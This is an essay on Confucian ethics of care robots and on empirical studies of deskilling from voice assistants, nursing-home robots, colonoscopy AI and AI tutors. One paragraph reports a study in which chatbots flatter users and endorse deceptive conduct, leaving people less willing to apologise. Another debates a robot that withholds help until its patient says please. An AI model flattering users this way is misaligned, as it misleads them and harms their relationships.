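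The second answer is weak because some standards depend on existing customs more than others. A rule against causing needless pain applies even to a machine nobody has seen before. Vallor's standard also needs no custom, only a judgment about whether people can still get practice. *Li* consists of customs, so it suffers first when they fall behind technology. This can happen without a break with all tradition. Mobile phones, for example, were common for years before people agreed on manners for using them.

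### Whose rituals?

Wong's 2022 handbook chapter, *Why Confucianism Matters for the Ethics of Technology*, was meant to develop the same approach more generally. In a draft, Wong concedes that non-Confucians can reasonably ask why *li* should be their standard, and he leaves the question for later work. He has the beginnings of a reply, because he usually speaks of the rituals of one's own community and tradition. A nursing home in Norway could therefore follow Norwegian manners without adopting traditional Confucian customs.

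But local customs can be unjust. Where custom expects daughters-in-law to feed and bathe old people, a robot that took over the work would break the ritual and might also let a woman take a job. To approve of that robot, Wong needs a standard for criticising custom. Confucians have one in benevolence and righteousness, but if these virtues decide the hard cases, ritual is no longer the final standard for design. *Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare* finds that existing arguments do not justify such robots on Confucian grounds. It avoids part of the problem by proposing its three-part protocol only for institutions whose patients and families follow a Confucian way of life.

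The question of who is bound also bears on Wong's disagreement with the folk paradigm. He uses *li* to fill in Liu's first rule, and so reserves roles for people no matter how well a robot performs them. To persuade anyone who doesn't share the Confucian view of persons, he may need the defence he dismissed as ad hoc, which is that some roles are worth keeping in themselves. If he accepted it only for family roles, the widow's son would have his place at the table, but the proposal would do much less for nurses, whose skills Vallor also meant to protect.

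### When a robot's care is good enough

Wong is more welcoming to robots in the handbook draft than in the 2019 article. He sides with Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley, who argue that a robot needs no mental states to perform caring acts. They hold that its gestures, movements and speech are enough for a caring relation, and that human carers under stress sometimes keep up such a relation only by pretending. Wong accepts robotic care if the robot behaves as carers in the patients' community ought to behave and the patients see its behaviour as care. For example, if people in a patient's village offer food with both hands, a robot that pushes a bowl across the table with one gripper would not be acceptable.

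In 2019 Wong asked whether a robot displaces the people who owe the care, whereas in the draft he asks whether its manner is right. The widow's robot could follow local manners perfectly and still leave her without family at dinner. The two texts are compatible if a robot has to pass both tests, and the draft's distinction between what *li* communicates and how it forms character can support that requirement. A polite robot may communicate care to the widow while nobody in her family practises any. Wong does not draw this conclusion himself.

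Another difficulty is that Confucius required a son to feed his parents with respect, and a robot feels none. If correct gestures are enough for a machine, Wong has to explain why they are not enough for a distracted son.

The ethicist Tae Wan Kim would give robots a fuller part in ritual. In a 2023 announcement from Carnegie Mellon University, he proposes treating them as participants in rites, with role obligations instead of rights. He argues that people who make robots in their own image and then treat them badly "degrade" themselves. On this view, the widow and her feeding robot might have their own mealtime ritual. Wong could then hardly object that ritual had disappeared from her house. He would have to say that it was the wrong ritual, or that she was sharing it with the wrong partner.

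### Correcting people for their own good

Wong mentions the risk of paternalism in a note to the 2019 article and refers readers to other work. The handbook draft leaves open how far it is acceptable to shape people's feelings. Alexis Elder discusses this problem in *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots for Geriatric Patients*, using a fictional case that Draper and Sorell had presented to focus groups. In the case, Nina, who is seventy and has had a stroke, shouts at her daughter and has driven away two cleaners, although she is usually polite to her friends. Her robot won't help until she says please, which infuriates her. Many participants, especially older ones, thought a mere machine had no right to control her behaviour.

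Draper and Sorell defend the robot as part of Nina's rehabilitation, because better manners will help her return to social life. Elder replies that this reason does not apply to a patient in a hospice, or to one whose habits are too old to change. Elder thinks a better reason is to protect the bond between Nina and her daughter, and uses the Confucian idea of filial piety to explain how. Filial piety is not the same as obedience. The legendary king Shun married without asking his abusive parents, because giving up marriage for their sake would have made him bitter towards them. Children also have a duty to remonstrate with parents who do wrong, and the *Book of Rites* advises them to do so in a low tone and a soft voice. Elder suggests that a robot could give carers a break from abuse, or answer an insult with "that's not nice!", though in some families a relative's reproach would work better.

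This is close to Wong's third rule, since the machine supports a relationship but leaves it to the people in it. Elder also argues that non-Confucians can accept the argument, which requires only the common wish to keep affection and trust in a family without ignoring bad behaviour. The proposal is still paternalistic, because the robot corrects a grown woman who has not asked for it. But a mild reproach is very different from withholding help from someone who depends on it. The passages on gentle remonstrance favour the reproach, while Elder would allow both.

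Wong has since turned to machines that act in their owner's name. In March 2025, by then at Hong Kong Baptist University, he gave a talk called *Digital Doppelgangers, Moral Deskilling, and the Fragmented Identity* at the AI & Humanity Lab's *Philosophy of AI in Asia Workshop*. Generative AI can imitate a particular person's attitudes and behaviour fairly well after a two-hour interview, and technology companies imagine such doubles attending meetings and keeping up relationships. Wong argues that using them will morally deskill people, even on non-Confucian accounts of moral growth. He also describes a new harm, a "fragmented identity", in which people have to reconcile conflicting stories and images of themselves. If your double sends a bereaved neighbour a kinder letter than you would have written, she will expect the same kindness when she next meets you. The feeding robot does not raise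 this problem, because nobody mistakes it for the son whose task it takes over.

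## What studies of voice assistants, care robots and AI tools show

*Rituals and Machines* makes claims about how machines affect people but reports no data. It opens with a common worry, that voice assistants such as Alexa make their users rude, especially children. This is plausible because an assistant follows orders, can be interrupted and needs no thanks, so a child who uses one every day gets a lot of practice in giving orders. Finding out whether this practice makes children ruder would require observing how they talk to people.

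### A magic word for slow talkers

In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied 22 children aged five to ten. Each child chatted with a tablet character controlled by a hidden researcher. Now and then the character slowed its speech to a fifth of the normal rate, and the child could speed it up again by saying "bungo". All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder. They then talked to a second character, to a parent and to an unfamiliar researcher, each of whom also slowed down at times without explaining why.

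Seventeen children said "bungo" to the second character. Three parents didn't slow down in time, but of the other 19 children, 13 (68%) used the word with their parent. Only 4 of 22 (18%) used it with the researcher, and most of the others waited patiently while she dragged out her questions. When parents repeated the test at home, 11 of 20 reported that the child said it there too.

The children said the word matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully, and several parents called it an inside joke. Two children were annoyed instead, and one begged her mother to stop turning into a robot.

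A Confucian could find this encouraging, because *li* requires different conduct towards a parent and a stranger, and the children made that distinction without instruction. They seem to have already had manners that one session with a machine did not displace. But Hiniker and colleagues measured whether a word spread, not whether the children were respectful. Families differ on whether interrupting your mother by shouting "bungo!" is playful or rude.

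The study can't show much about rudeness, because a nonsense word expresses no contempt, whereas a child who gets used to barking orders may pick up an attitude along with the words. One session of about 46 minutes also can't show what years of daily use do. The stranger always came after the parent and was conducting an interview, so the order or the formality may explain part of the difference. No comparison group learned the word from a person, so we don't know whether it mattered that the teacher was a machine.

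### Making people say "please"

After parents complained, Amazon added a mode in which Alexa obeyed only requests that included "please", and later switched to praising children who said it. Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines doubted that this would make anyone more polite, because in English "please" at the start of a sentence usually introduces an order ("Please bring me a coffee"). An indirect request, such as "Could you bring me a coffee?", is normally more polite. So the researchers varied the wakeword, the phrase a device waits for before it starts listening, and counted indirect requests.

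Williams, Grollman and colleagues, in *Excuse Me, Robot*, had 30 students give four food orders to Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a pretend restaurant. Students who had to begin with "Excuse me, Pepper" made an average of 3.7 indirect requests, compared with 2.3 for those who had to say "Hey, Pepper". The evidence was weak, since the results were only about two and a half times as likely if the opening phrase mattered as if it didn't. The analysis covered only what the students said to the robot.

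Wen, Barton and colleagues (2022) added a third wakeword, "[Name], please", in an online experiment with 90 people who typed their requests. This backfired, as people who had to use it made fewer indirect requests to the robot than the other two groups did. They also made fewer indirect requests to their human teammates, although they wrote "please" to them more often.

Wen, Hanson and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Start*, repeated the test in person with 69 people, most of them students at an engineering university. Each participant told Pepper to pass ten orders to a kitchen, and after each order sent one of two human drivers to deliver it. The drivers were working for the researchers. The table gives the average share of each participant's requests.

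| Required phrase | Indirect requests to the robot | Requests to people with "please" |
|---|---|---|
| "Excuse me, Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
| "Hey, Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
| "Pepper, please" | 27% | 46% |

Only the results for the robot matched those of the online experiment. Participants made between 74% and 86% of their requests to the drivers indirectly, whatever wording they had to use with Pepper, so bluntness towards the robot didn't carry over to people. The word "please" did carry over to some extent, with moderate evidence of a difference between the "please" and "Hey" groups, but the other comparisons were inconclusive.

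Wen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different online results. People in the online chat may not have believed that their human teammates were human. Or people may be so polite face to face that a wakeword makes no difference. If the second explanation is right, manners are less at risk in face-to-face care than in text messages.

For Wong, these experiments are a warning about what to build into a machine. If a designer requires a polite word, users may say it without making their requests more polite, much as the bad son in Confucius's example feeds his parents but shows them no respect. Williams and colleagues come close to Wong's idea when they recommend "Excuse me" partly as an opportunity for "ritualization", because rituals help a community keep up its values. But they counted sentence forms over four food orders and did not measure anyone's values. They also cite an earlier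 experiment in which an assistant rebuked adults for leaving out "please". The adults said it more often but liked the assistant less, so owners may also dislike a phone that shouts at them.

None of the three experiments had a group that used no device, so they can show that one wakeword works better than another, but not that voice assistants make people ruder. The interaction in the 2023 experiment lasted only five to seven minutes. The experiments also used an older kind of machine, which carried out a command after a set phrase. People now have long conversations with chatbots, often about other people.

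### Chatbots that take your side

Chatbots may affect conduct more through the advice they give than through the manners people use with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated its answers more highly.

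An apology is a good example of what both Vallor and Wong want to protect, because it takes skill and every community has forms for it. The chatbot in these experiments did not apologise on anyone's behalf, so people could still practise apologising, but they came away with less reason to do so.

The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do after using the chatbot, not how well they apologise or whether those who put off apologising did so a week later. The harm also came from flattery, which developers can reduce. A chatbot that asked how the quarrel looked to the other person might have the opposite effect, which Vallor would call moral upskilling. Longer-term evidence is weaker. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* cites papers that link over-reliance on chatbots and digital platforms with isolation and reduced empathy, but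 these are correlations, and lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

### Robots in nursing homes

Vallor feared that robots would take over the hours at the bedside in which carers learn empathy. Japan is a good place to look for this because it has put a good deal of public money into care robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes his fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home that was trying out three of them. Hug was a lifting machine, Paro was a furry robotic seal, and Pepper was the humanoid model that took the food orders in Colorado.

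None of the three robots saved much work. Carers gave up on Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took time they would otherwise have spent with residents. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but residents joined in only if a carer stood beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions. Many residents liked Paro, but one tried to strip off its fur and another wouldn't eat or go to bed without it, so staff had to watch them. Someone also had to move, clean, start up and explain the robots.

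These robots changed human contact more than they removed it, because carers spent some of their time with residents looking after a robot. This partly supports Vallor's view that a clumsy robot is less of a threat. The carer beside Pepper was still in the room, but she was copying a machine, and she probably learned less about the residents than she would have by leading the exercises herself. The time spent looking after robots also casts doubt on whether the lifting robot, on which Vallor and Wong agree, is an easy case, because a hoist gives a carer more time for conversation only if it is quicker than lifting by hand.

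While Wright studied one home closely, the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka looked at staffing across many homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). Well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the economists used regional differences in robot subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. They found that homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter burden of care.

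So these homes, at least, did not use robots to cut staff. If carers stay longer, they have more time to learn from the people they look after. But a staffing figure doesn't show what carers did with their time, and more workers on flexible contracts could mean that residents see more workers they don't know. Neither study measured empathy or any other moral skill, and neither involved the case Wong's argument depends on, a robot that patients prefer to a good human carer.

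### Doctors who look for polyps

The best measurements of skill loss come from medicine and concern technical rather than moral skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

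Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the tool was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average.

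A drop of six percentage points is large, but the study was not randomised, and the patients differed between the two periods. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collect other published criticisms. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each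 patient.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

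The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and end once the tool is removed. If so, the doctors' underlying skill may be intact, but the loss could persist in hospitals that never remove the tool. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the others may have been improving with experience, which would hide any harm from the AI.

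In 2026 *Scientific American* reported a survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that over-reliance on AI would erode their skills. But there is still little evidence that this has happened. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

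The Polish doctors had learned their trade long before they started using the AI, but Vallor's most serious warning was about people who hand care over to machines before learning how to give it themselves. Medical educators call this "never-skilling", and the most relevant experiments so far are with students.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of AI tools. In a field experiment in secondary-school mathematics, students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more practice problems, but when they lost the tool, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. In three other randomised trials, 1,222 participants worked on mathematics or reading comprehension, some of them with AI help. After a single session of 10 to 15 minutes, those who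 had used AI solved fewer problems without it than those who had not, and in two of the three trials they were also more likely to give up.

These results support the second step of Vallor's argument, that people learn a skill through practice, at least for school subjects. The hint-giving tutor also resembles the care robot that gets the old man ready for tea but leaves the visit to his daughter. Both machines help while a person still does the part that matters. This design doesn't guarantee learning, however. In a two-year trial that Richardson and colleagues also describe, a tutor designed to coach students produced only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software.

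How far any of this applies to patience or tact is uncertain. Richardson and colleagues believe that practical wisdom forms slowly, through difficult work that people are tempted to hand over to an assistant, but no randomised trial has followed such abilities over the years they take to develop. Richardson and colleagues also consider it unclear whether the harm extends to skills that people already have. Nobody can count the times a nurse failed to notice that a patient was frightened as simply as a teacher can mark a maths test or a pathologist can check whether a growth was an adenoma.

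Aviation offers a closer parallel. Margondai and colleagues report that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, work out what has gone wrong and decide what to do next. Moral skill also begins with noticing what a situation requires. If the same pattern held in care, a nurse who worked with robots might still handle patients gently but become slower to see when they need it. This is only an analogy, though, and other technologies can strengthen skills. The same paper cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

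### Has anyone tested moral deskilling, or *li*?

Very little research measures moral deskilling directly. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* gathered 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical, and only 21 of those covered recent AI tools. The AI studies relied heavily on self-reports, a particular problem here because someone who has stopped noticing other people's distress is unlikely to report the change. The review's section on moral deskilling highlights one quasi-experimental classroom study, whose results were consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflective work. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, and it deliberately collected only evidence of harm, so it does not show how often technology improves moral skill.

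None of the studies described here tests *li* itself. The wakeword experiments come closest, because they prescribe a form of words and examine its effects. But a company's wakeword for a robot is not a ritual that a community shares, and the participants in Colorado had no role to live up to beyond customer or dispatcher. Hiniker and colleagues did not give the children a custom to follow either, although the children's tact with the stranger suggests that they already had some customs.

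A proper test would have to separate the effects of ritual from those of practice. Researchers could take two nursing homes with the same washing robot and give carers in both the same number of hours with residents. In one home the carers would keep up the customary greeting before the wash, and in the other they would spend the time however they liked. If Wong is right, carers in the first home should later treat residents better, including in situations the custom doesn't cover. If both groups treated residents equally well, the hours of contact would be what matters, as Vallor's account predicts.
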